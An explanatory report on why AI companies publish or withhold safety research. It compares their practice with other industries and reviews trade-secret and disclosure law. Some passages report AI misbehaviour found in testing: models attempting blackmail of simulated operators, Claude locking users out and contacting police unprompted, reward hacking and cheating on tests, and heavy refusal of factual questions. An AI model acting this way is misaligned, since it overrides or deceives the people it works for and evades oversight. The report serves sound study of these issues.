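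Strauss and colleagues are more worried about how little companies publish on high-risk areas. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or the other such areas they searched for. Companies also keep detailed records of how people use their products, which could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. The researchers think fear of lawsuits and competitive pressure both give companies a reason not to release these records. Withholding this evidence of harm has little to do with protecting a good method.

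A count of papers has a more basic weakness, because it can't include unpublished work. Suppose a company finishes 50 safety projects one year and publishes 40, then finishes 200 the next year but still publishes 40. Its count stays the same, but the share it publishes falls from 80% to 20%. The count also leaves out system cards, such as the one in which Anthropic reported how much less Claude 4 cheated. And it ends in March 2025, just before the public learned of DeepMind's new rules.

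### The essay on safety hoarding

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a participant in the MATS research programme, examines what companies leave unpublished. Its definition of safety hoarding includes delaying important research for commercial gain. The essay attributes any hoarding to managers, lawyers and communications staff, not to the researchers.

The essay lists seven incentives for companies to withhold safety research. For example, a company may want a reputation as the only safe supplier. It may not want to give rivals a method that makes models more useful, such as a fix for reward hacking, or research that would improve their models in ways unrelated to safety. If it expects stricter laws, it can withhold its methods until the laws take effect and then comply before its competitors do. It may also wait to publish until the public cares more about safety, when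 the work would attract more attention.

The last two incentives have more to do with embarrassment. A company that finds a good safety method but thinks it too expensive may keep quiet about it so that nobody asks why the company isn't using it. A paper that describes a danger, especially human extinction, without offering a solution also makes the company that publishes it look bad.

Some of these incentives are weaker than they seem. The author thinks a company could gain by waiting for the public to care, but concedes that waiting is risky because rivals may find the method first and reputations take years to build. A reader objected to the first incentive, arguing that customers who buy from a safe supplier to protect humanity should also want it to share its methods, since sharing protects humanity too. On this view, secrecy appeals only to customers who care about their own safety.

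Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons. "Most of the work which is done isn't published," he added. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had published most of its work on risks to human survival, but later cautioned that he was unusually willing to ignore pressure, so his experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks.

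Two other former OpenAI employees spoke anonymously for the essay. One, who had worked on policy, said it was increasingly difficult to get papers approved, especially those that raised a problem without solving it. The other said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI later disbanded, had mostly been free to publish, and that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally".

French-Owen and Gao would both be right if OpenAI publishes most of its research on catastrophe but little of its practical work. OpenAI would then be most secretive where its customers benefit most, as the commercial argument predicts. But practical work often consists of many small engineering improvements that nobody would think worth a paper, so much of it would go unpublished even without a commercial reason to withhold it. One OpenAI employee thought the company simply valued getting improvements into its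 products more than writing about them.

A prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff told the essay's author in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The author got the impression that Anthropic weighed the benefit of each release against its dangers and commercial costs, and leaned towards publishing. A second researcher said in 2025 that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but had to consider the effort.

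*On closed-door AI safety research* relies on the Financial Times for information about Google DeepMind. Its author heard directly from only a few people, who chose to talk and could each see only part of a company. The author is confident that the companies keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why, and thinks that lack of time and the small size of many improvements probably explain most of the withholding.

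### OpenAI's hidden reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company withheld this text, known as the chain of thought, and showed users a summary written by a model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, "competitive advantage", and the chance to monitor the model's reasoning as considerations in that decision.

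The last of these is a safety argument. If the model's reasoning is honest, OpenAI's staff can read it for signs that the model is, for example, trying to manipulate a user. If OpenAI trains the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, the model may learn to leave out the bad parts and still act on them. So OpenAI decided not to train the reasoning to follow its policies, and for that reason did not want to show it to users.

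This is a good reason not to train the reasoning, but a weaker reason to hide it. OpenAI could have shown users the text with a warning and still not trained on it, though offensive passages would then have brought complaints and pressure to clean them up. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals training their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. That worry was realistic, because a rival can learn more from the full reasoning than from the answer alone. OpenAI later accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of building its R1 model partly by distilling OpenAI's models.

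OpenAI published safety results for o1. On a set of difficult prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, an early version called o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the older GPT-4o. It also refused slightly fewer harmless requests. OpenAI credited part of the improvement to teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, but did not explain how to do this.

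In December 2024, OpenAI staff published a fuller account of the safety method, called deliberative alignment. They gave the model the text of the safety rules, collected examples in which it reasoned about them well, and trained it on those examples with the rules removed. OpenAI released the method after three months but kept the model's raw reasoning hidden, which suggests that the company was protecting the model's general reasoning ability more than the safety method.

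OpenAI's later choices also suggest a commercial motive. Its commercial reasoning models continued to show only summaries of their reasoning in 2025, but when it released the open-weight gpt-oss models that August, anyone who ran them could read their reasoning in full. These models were weaker than OpenAI's best, so a rival had less to gain by copying them. Safety may have played a part too, since OpenAI advised developers not to show the raw reasoning to their own users.

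### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and authors had to persuade several colleagues before they could release anything.

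A six-month delay in publishing makes sense as protection for a commercial lead, because DeepMind may have built a technique into a product and started on the next technique before rivals read about it. The delay makes less sense as a precaution against misuse, because a method that helps someone do harm will usually still help six months later, unless developers have fixed the weakness it exploits.

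DeepMind reportedly blocked other papers altogether. Some would have embarrassed the company by comparing Gemini unfavourably with rival models. Others revealed weaknesses in competitors' models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that researchers described this happening to work on OpenAI's models. ITdaily reports that DeepMind didn't want to seem hostile. It may also have feared that OpenAI would respond with a paper about Gemini. If DeepMind had only wanted to win customers, it should have been eager to publish the papers about its competitors' weaknesses.

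The embargo delayed rivals' access to methods, while blocking the comparisons withheld results from everyone. With Claude 4, Anthropic published the results and kept most of the method private. Withholding results, as DeepMind did, is worse for customers and regulators, who need honest comparisons to choose a safer model but don't need to know how its developer trained it.

According to Nolan, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had changed its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere. The company did continue to release safety research, including a paper that same month of more than 100 pages on its approach to the safety of highly advanced AI. But competitors can copy much less from a description of this kind than from a short paper with working code.

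### Specifications and tests that anyone may copy

AI companies publish some of their safety work for anyone, including competitors, to copy and adapt. OpenAI released its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, into the public domain in February 2025. Anthropic did the same with a new constitution for Claude in January 2026.

A company loses little by publishing a document that describes how its model should behave, because rivals can't learn from the text how to make a model follow it. Customers can compare the model's behavior with the document and hold the company to it. If other developers adopt parts of the text, the company has also influenced what people expect of every model.

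A company shares more when it releases a testing tool. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a program in which one AI model holds long test conversations with another and a third grades the results. Anyone can run it, including a competitor that wants to find faults in its own model. However, a company can release such a program and still keep its best test scenarios for its own staff and AI agents.

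Companies seem less willing to write about faults they haven't fixed. The public learned from a Wall Street Journal report why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A detailed paper on the model's failure to stay within its limits could have helped other developers look for the same fault in their own models. But it would have described a problem without a solution, the kind of paper the former OpenAI policy researcher found hardest to publish.

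Anthropic has been criticised for publishing safety test results. Its system card for Claude 4 said that in staged tests where users were doing something seriously wrong, the model sometimes locked them out of their systems or emailed the media and the police. A reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* complained that news stories vilified Claude and that Anthropic was being punished for its openness. Another reader thought the company had presented the behaviour as a desirable feature, though the card called it one of the "concerning extremes". A manager at another company could reasonably have concluded that it was safer not to run such tests, or not to talk about them.

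### Telling the motives apart

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a company is withholding safety research for profit or for other reasons. Some research, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards, may be an information hazard, meaning true information that would help someone do harm. Lawyers may worry that a paper would become evidence in a lawsuit. A company may also keep a test private because it loses its value if its questions end up in the training data of the models it is meant to measure. Publication could even affect how models behave, because they learn from text about AI. A paper on how staff secretly watch a model might teach a later model to hide its intentions.

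Two questions help separate these motives: would the company share the work privately with a rival, and would it publish the work after a delay? The table lists the answers expected for each motive.

| Motive | Share privately with a rival? | Publish after a delay? | What the company would still publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | No, unless it gets something as good in return | Yes, once rivals have caught up | Results that impress customers |
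| Information hazard | Yes, if the rival is careful and needs the same defence | Only when the weakness no longer matters | General findings without the dangerous details |
| Publishing effort | Yes, as rough notes or in conversation | Perhaps, if someone finds the time | Its most impressive research |
| Legal exposure | No, because a court could obtain the messages | Perhaps, when the legal risk has passed | Methods, but not evidence of harm |
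| Embarrassment | Perhaps, if the rival will keep quiet | Yes, once it has fixed the problem | Favourable results |
| Test contamination | Yes, if the rival keeps the test out of its training data | Yes, when it retires the test | Scores and a description of the test |

Of the motives in the table, only the commercial one depends on whether the other developer competes for the same customers. A company that refuses to give a method to its closest competitor but offers it to a university, or to a developer with different customers, is probably protecting its sales. If it refuses everyone, including careful and discreet developers with different customers, legal advice is the more likely reason.

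The test is inconclusive for Anthropic's work on reward hacking. The company published an impressive result and withheld the details, as the commercial motive predicts, and some of its staff helped publish a related method five months later, after Claude 4 had gone on sale. But staff who were busy releasing a model might also have written a short summary first and a full paper when they had time. Anthropic's papers on its misuse classifiers are easier to interpret. They describe the system in detail, although attackers can read them and competitors can copy the methods behind the savings, so security and commercial concerns were not enough to prevent publication.

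Outsiders can rarely tell which safety methods a company has withheld or whether it has offered them to rivals. Companies don't list the papers they have decided not to publish, and they make such offers privately. Even when a company clearly refuses a rival's request for a method, an outsider may learn little about why. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the company withheld the method for profit or because nobody had time to write it up. If the company would refuse 90% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, a refusal raises the chance that profit was the reason from 50% to 75%. But competition law may make the company's lawyers wary of any exchange with a rival. If they would block 80% of requests even when the company had nothing to protect, a refusal raises the chance only to 53%.

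A company can have several reasons for withholding the same information. OpenAI gave both a safety reason and a commercial one for hiding o1's reasoning, and might have hidden it for either alone. A researcher may oppose publishing a paper because it could be hazardous, a lawyer because it could lead to a lawsuit, and a manager because it could hurt sales. All three may be sincere, and the company can then truthfully give whichever reason sounds best.

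*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests letting independent auditors see all of a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement. Auditors could count what the company withheld, which no survey of published papers can do, and check whether it published methods that help sales as often and as quickly as methods that don't. If it did, profit would be an unlikely explanation for its secrecy. Auditors would need to see the reasons staff wrote down when they made each decision, because a company that expects an audit has an incentive to describe its past motives favorably.

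## How other industries treated safety knowledge

Companies in other industries have also had to decide whether to help their competitors avoid accidents. Developers of driverless cars keep most of what they learn from crashes to themselves, while airlines and nuclear operators share much of what they learn from accidents with each other. Volvo let every carmaker use its seat belt design. AI companies resemble all of these in some ways, but they are most like the developers of driverless cars.

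### Driverless cars

In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined why autonomous vehicle developers rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people who worked with such data, each at a different organisation, by video for 50 to 90 minutes. Six worked for traditional vehicle makers and suppliers, and the other six, including a professor, worked for organisations specialising in autonomous driving.

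All the interviewees thought sharing data would be useful. One complained that test cars around the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over". Earlier researchers had blamed the lack of sharing on privacy and the cost of handling so much data, but the interviewees thought companies could deal with both, since they already blur faces and limit what they store. They worried more about what competitors could learn from the data.

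A self-driving car company records far more driving than anyone can watch, so much of the work is finding and labelling the dangerous moments. The labels then show what the company counts as dangerous. One engineer's team looked for people lying on the ground, because cyclists and motorcyclists are likely to end up there after a serious collision. Crash data can also reveal how a company's sensors and software work, which situations they still can't handle, and who might be legally to blame.

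The interviewees were open about the commercial motive. One said that if you find the solutions first, "you're the first to go to market". Another's company had stopped outsourcing its labelling and built a staff of 600 to 700 people in the United States to do it. Many believed that their own company led in some type of data work but accepted that none led in all of them, which would mean that every company could learn from the others.

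Regulators get much less data than the companies hold. California requires a written report of each collision, and the recorders that European law now requires leave out detailed information about the car's location and movement. The data that companies release to the public mostly covers ordinary driving. None of the twelve reported using outside crash data to design a vehicle.

The study is small, and Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts because companies guard their intellectual property. People who agree to talk are probably more open than their colleagues. The interviews also show what staff believe about competition, not how many sales a company would lose by sharing.

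The researchers mainly propose separating the dangerous situation from the company's response to it. Developers could add a cyclist falling at a junction to a shared simulator without revealing how their cars recognise the fall. The researchers also suggest common safety tests, payments towards the cost of preparing data, and rules that distinguish knowledge everyone needs from designs a company may keep private. Universities could act as go-betweens, and several interviewees said they would be more willing to share with academics. Some also described federated learning, in which each company trains a common model on its own data and shares the improved model instead of the data.

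An AI company could likewise share the tasks on which its model cheated and keep secret the training that stopped the cheating. But this secrecy would protect the company less than it protects carmakers. Chen and colleagues' AI agents used good tests to develop working safety methods within two days, so a company that shares its best tests may also reveal much of the solution.

### Volvo's seat belt

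In the popular account, Volvo invented the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and immediately gave the patent away to save lives. Volvo Cars' *debunking 7 myths around safety belts* gives much the same account and adds that the belt was very soon in virtually every car in the world.

Volvo held the patent on the three-point seatbelt but does not seem to have asked other carmakers for royalties, according to Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962*. The date of that decision is less certain. The inventor, Nils Bohlin, applied for an American patent in August 1959 and received it in July 1962, so Volvo had no American patent to give away in 1959. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* seems to place the decision around 1963, by which time every new Volvo had front seatbelts. A popular account says Volvo decided the belt was worth more as a free life-saver than as a source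 of profit. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced that account to a 2013 retrospective.

Volvo may have given up less than the story implies. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the office was unsure whether Bohlin's belt was new enough to patent, because another three-point belt already existed. A rival might have challenged the patent instead of paying. Volvo also had no secret to protect, since anyone could see how the belt worked by looking at it. It gave up royalties and gained a reputation for safety that it still advertises. It was slower to share the rest of its research. Volvo Cars put its safety knowledge into a central public library only sixty years after the belt appeared.

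Other carmakers and their customers were slow to adopt the freely shared seat belt design, at least in Germany. According to the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, new cars there didn't have to have belts until 1974. Many drivers still didn't wear them, and usage rose from about 60% to more than 90% only after the government introduced a fine in 1984. If an AI company publishes a safety method that annoys users, its rivals could take just as long to adopt it.

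None of these accounts mentions an accident, regulator or insurer that pushed Volvo into its decision. Airlines and nuclear operators were under much more pressure.

### Airlines

In the 1950s only 20% of Americans were willing to fly. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked at other dangerous industries after the 2010 spill, says airlines know that they all suffer if the public distrusts one of them. Yet until 2008 airlines had no robust way to compare their safety records with the rest of the industry's, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

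In 2007, the aviation industry and its American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), launched a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). As the FAA (2020) described it to Congress, airlines contribute flight-recorder data and staff safety reports. MITRE, which runs a federally funded research centre, acts as a trusted third party and removes details such as the aircraft's tail number. Analysts then look for hazards that recur across the industry, and each airline can compare itself with an anonymous average.

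Airlines would not hand over sensitive data until these protections were in place. The rules also forbid using the data for punishment or any purpose other than safety, which presumably rules out using it in advertising. ASIAS began with a few airlines and fewer than a million flight records. By 2020 it had 45 airlines, including all the major American ones, and more than 31 million records.

Keeping safety data private can prevent the people who check an airline's safety from seeing it. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that FAA inspectors still had only limited access to the system.

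Collecting data also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA had data on repeated close encounters near the airport but didn't analyse it sufficiently or act in time. A witness told the board's investigators that FAA staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they "made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Protecting companies from punishment is of little use if their employees, or the regulator's, still fear being punished.

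### Nuclear operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. One of the nuclear industry's leaders later told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that by April and May many of them saw that they "had best establish a mechanism to help each other focus on safety". In December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

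INPO had 26 member utilities with 104 reactors when the oil spill commission studied it. It inspects every site every 24 months with a team of about 20 people. Many of them are on loan from other utilities and take what they learn back to their own plants. INPO also sends useful lessons to all its members with the name of the site removed.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each site from 1 (best) to 5, and the public never sees the grades. But once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives and shows them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it at the meeting. INPO also tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems at particular plants.

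GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) notes that INPO has no legal authority over the utilities. Leaving INPO would still be expensive, because the utilities' mutual insurer charges less for plants with good INPO grades. A utility that left would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and the commission thought the utility would probably face losing its insurance.

Criticism from INPO can also end executives' careers. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. The NRC eventually shut the plant down, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan to restart it. Several of the owner's top executives lost their jobs.

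The commission partly credits INPO with a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s, but government oversight changed over the same period, so their effects are hard to separate. Members have also benefited financially. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes research from 1998 which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Most American utilities then had regional monopolies, so a member that helped another run its reactors better did not lose customers to it.

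New companies are less eager to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine developers in a government programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Several said they might join later, and one thought it too early to commit. A former NRC official told him that newcomers haven't seen the benefits and are more likely to regard INPO as red tape.

### The conditions, and whether AI companies meet them

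Four conditions help explain why airlines and utilities share. The entries for exposure are judgements.

| | Exposure to rivals' accidents | Outside pressure to share | Removal of names | Protection from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Moderate | Basic crash reports only | No | Little |
| Volvo's belt | Low | None known | Not needed | Not needed |
| Airlines | High | Voluntary, but the regulator takes part | Yes | Yes |
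| Nuclear operators | Very high | Strong, from the insurer and regulator | In shared lessons, but not in grades shown to chief executives | Partial |

Volvo shared its three-point seat belt design without any of them, so they are not necessary when a company shares a design that rivals could see anyway. They matter more when the company would be sharing records of its own failures.

So far, AI companies seem to be harmed less by one another's accidents than airlines or utilities are. The Three Mile Island meltdown kept the US nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, whereas Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the security incidents of 2026. A serious enough accident could change this quickly, as the meltdown did for the utilities, but any knowledge the companies shared afterward would come too late to prevent that accident.

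Companies that depend on one another's reputations may still need outside pressure to keep safety standards high. Offshore oil companies are in this position, but their trade association both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation. Industry representatives told the oil spill commission that the association's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation.

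No insurer has this sort of power over AI companies, but one that covered them only for ordinary losses, such as a model breaking into a customer's systems, could insist that they report failures to one another. It wouldn't have to cover a catastrophe, which Anthropic has warned could cost more than the insurance industry could pay. The nuclear insurer likewise covers only losses at the plant itself, and federal law limits what operators owe for an accident.

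Removing names from reports would work less well for AI companies because there are so few of them. With 45 airlines, each can suspect 44 others of being behind an anonymous report. If the three leading AI companies pooled reports, each would recognize its own and have only two candidates for the rest, and the details of a failure could easily reveal which one it was. Including smaller developers would make members harder to identify, but it would also give the knowledge to more competitors.

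AI companies would also want protection from punishment, since reports of their failures could lead to lawsuits or hostile news stories. INPO and ASIAS provide some protection by keeping results from the public, but this also stops customers from using the results to choose a safer supplier. Anthropic did the reverse with its reward-hacking fixes for Claude 4, publishing the results and keeping most of the method secret. Utilities don't need good safety grades to win customers, but AI companies want to advertise theirs, so they may resist a system that hides all results. If they accepted one, customers would lose information.

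### Where the comparison fails

Much of the safety knowledge airlines share doesn't help them take one another's customers. An airline that learns about a dangerous approach to a runway becomes safer, but its flights don't become faster or cheaper. In AI, a single piece of knowledge may improve both safety and capability, as fixes for faked tests do.

Companies sometimes share safety knowledge even when it also improves their commercial performance. Advice from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), for example, made reactors more productive as well as safer. Sharing becomes harder when the companies also compete for the same customers, as driverless-car developers do. By this reasoning, AI companies are likely to guard their fixes for reward hacking as closely as those developers guard their crash data, but to be more willing to share their safeguards against weapons misuse.

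AI products also change much faster. More than 80% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from models less than six months old. A company that replaced its main models every six months could go through three generations between two inspections on INPO's schedule. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so an old report stays useful, but lessons about one AI model may not apply to another. The warning that sharply reduced Claude Sonnet 4's cheating had no effect on Sonnet 3.7's.

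AI companies replace models quickly, so a company that waits until it has retired a model before sharing what it learned gives away less of its advantage. But rivals would then learn of a fault months late and might sell models with the same fault in the meantime. The aviation data-sharing program ASIAS launched in 2007, and its demonstration project for combining flight-recorder data with safety reports ended only in 2015. An AI company planning to release a model next month could not wait that long for a warning about it.

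## Sharing with rivals under trade-secret and antitrust law

A company that doesn't want to publish a safety method can still explain it to chosen competitors under a confidentiality agreement, warn them about a fault, or let them test its models without saying how it trained them. American AI companies have done a little of this since 2025. Trade-secret law protects a method only while it stays secret, which limits how much companies can safely tell one another. Antitrust law forbids certain agreements between competitors, so it also restricts what they can do together with what they learn.

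### What the companies exchange

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about exploitable weaknesses in their models and safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into or tamper with a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one member finds that a certain phrasing gets a request past its misuse classifier, it can tell the others, who can try the same phrasing on their own classifiers and fix them before attackers find it. The first company can do this without revealing how it trained its classifier. A warning that someone is copying models through distillation would work in much the same way.

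The members lose few sales through the agreement, because customers seldom choose a supplier for its safeguards against weapons. But the members exchange this information privately, so outsiders can't count the warnings or tell whether one company receives more than it shares.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results that August. Each company gave the other API access to its models and relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Neither shared its training data, its training methods or the models themselves.

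Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and judged two of them, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, at least as well aligned overall as its own. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, often gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to make drugs or biological weapons. Every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator when it had a strong reason and a clear chance. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models made few errors in a test of factual accuracy because they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more of them wrong. Claude was good at following its operator's instructions when a user contradicted them, but it was easier to trick into breaking its rules than OpenAI's reasoning models were.

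A buyer has more reason to believe a good result when it comes from a rival than from the supplier, since the rival has nothing to gain by overstating it. Each company in the exchange had also agreed to the tests beforehand, so neither looked hostile when it published the results, a problem Google DeepMind reportedly had with papers about competitors' weaknesses.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already on sale. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have feared regulators would object to an exchange of unreleased models. A simpler commercial explanation is that an unreleased model shows a competitor what the company will sell next. Even ordinary access made the companies nervous. Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing the team of breaking its ban on using Claude to develop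 competing products. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unconnected to the tests.

The 2026 talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind aimed instead to agree on common standards. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*; Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). As of December 2026, only a news aggregator had reported that it had launched, so the launch is unconfirmed.

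The companies modelled the new body on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA has powers that the new body would lack, at least at first. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, Stan reports, but the White House's draft order for it didn't win enough support within the administration. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the original report, the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

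The new body would support outside testing of models before release, decide how companies should report safety incidents, spell out how they should keep earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this, but some members of the group doubt it has the resources to run all the tests new models need.

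None of these tasks requires a company to explain its methods to a competitor. The body would spread knowledge of what to measure and might make companies' results easier to compare, but companies would keep their most valuable methods to themselves.

### When a safety method is a trade secret

Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that almost any information can be a trade secret if it is secret and is commercially valuable because it is secret. To count as secret, the information must be unknown to the public, and its owner must take steps to protect it, such as using confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's changes to the training of Claude 4 could qualify, as could a private set of tests or a list of approaches that failed. Even the fact that a company is working on a particular ability can be a trade secret.

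Publishing a method permanently ends its trade-secret protection, because the method is no longer secret. American law forbids a rival to steal a secret method or get it from an employee who has promised not to reveal it. Unlike a patent, however, a trade secret doesn't stop a rival from using a method that it discovers independently or works out from a product it obtained lawfully. An AI company therefore has no trade-secret claim if a competitor's AI agents independently rediscover its safety method in two days.

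A patent would apply even to rivals who discovered the method independently, but an applicant has to describe the invention publicly. Patenting suited Volvo's seat belt, which anyone could inspect in a showroom, but it is a poor fit for a training method because the owner would have trouble finding out whether a rival had used it.

A company can share a method privately with one competitor and still protect it as a trade secret, provided that everyone who receives it promises to keep it confidential. But if the competitor releases a model with the same improvement a year after the two companies have fallen out, neither can easily prove whether the competitor's engineers used the secret or found their own solution, so a cautious lawyer may prefer that those engineers never see the method. *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to joint slowdowns, lists trade secrets,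 intellectual property and liability among the risks that companies would have to manage besides antitrust.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators such as METR lasting access, much like an employee's, to their systems, training and safety practices. An evaluator could then confirm that a safety method works without describing it to competitors. Any company can arrange this without a competitor's agreement. But if the same few people work inside several companies, each company has to trust them not to carry ideas from one to another.

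### What disclosure laws let companies leave out

Lawmakers have begun to require AI companies to publish some safety information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they test for catastrophic risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

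| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The safety framework | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce the risk |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to officials | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
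| May the company remove trade secrets from what it publishes? | Yes, but it must describe and justify the removals as far as it can | Yes | Yes |
| Who can see the full version? | The company must keep it for five years | State officials could ask for it under the 2025 draft | The EU's AI Office receives it |

Under the European approach, the AI Office gets the full framework, so a company can't use commercial secrecy to keep its testing procedures from the regulator, but customers and outside researchers may see only a summary. The American laws require companies to disclose more to the public but let them withhold some of it.

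Hattingh, writing before the state bills were final, argues that this exception could defeat their purpose. The bills asked developers to describe their testing procedures, which can be trade secrets. He imagines a company that invents a new and very efficient safety test. If competitors could reconstruct the test from its basic idea, the company could lawfully remove the whole description. The public would then know that the company had tested the model but not whether the test was good.

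Companies may also redact information that doesn't deserve protection. Often only a court ruling settles whether something is a trade secret, and until then a company can claim the status for anything that arguably fits, which on a generous reading might include embarrassing facts. As drafted, all four state bills that Hattingh examined required companies to explain their redactions, but none set a standard for the explanation. The Illinois and Michigan bills would have had an outside auditor check compliance, though Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would want to argue about trade-secret law. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

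The companies have a reasonable case for some redactions. They have less reason to develop new tests if they must immediately share those tests with competitors. A company that controls what goes into its framework could also respond to a strict rule by describing its work more vaguely. Some details would also help attackers, but the laws already allow redactions for public safety and cybersecurity, so a company doesn't need the trade-secret exception to withhold those details.

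Hattingh accepts that the secrets are valuable and would keep the exception for most of them. He would remove it for information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and would let a state's attorney general challenge a company's redactions. The company could then suggest another way to disclose the information without revealing its method. For the efficient test, it might publish how many dangerous models the test caught and how many it missed.

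He wants states to settle this early because American courts treat trade secrets as property. The government may owe compensation if it destroys a secret's value after leading the owner to expect confidentiality. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court protected pesticide data that the company had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but not data it submitted after a new law ended that promise. In 2002 an appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products, even though the state had never promised the tobacco companies secrecy. The companies had traditionally been allowed to keep their ingredients secret. Each year that AI companies can redact freely could strengthen a similar claim.

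Congress may replace the state rules. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, report incidents and submit to independent verification. The office of one of its sponsors said the act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The bill had not become law by late November.

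### What competitors may tell each other

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

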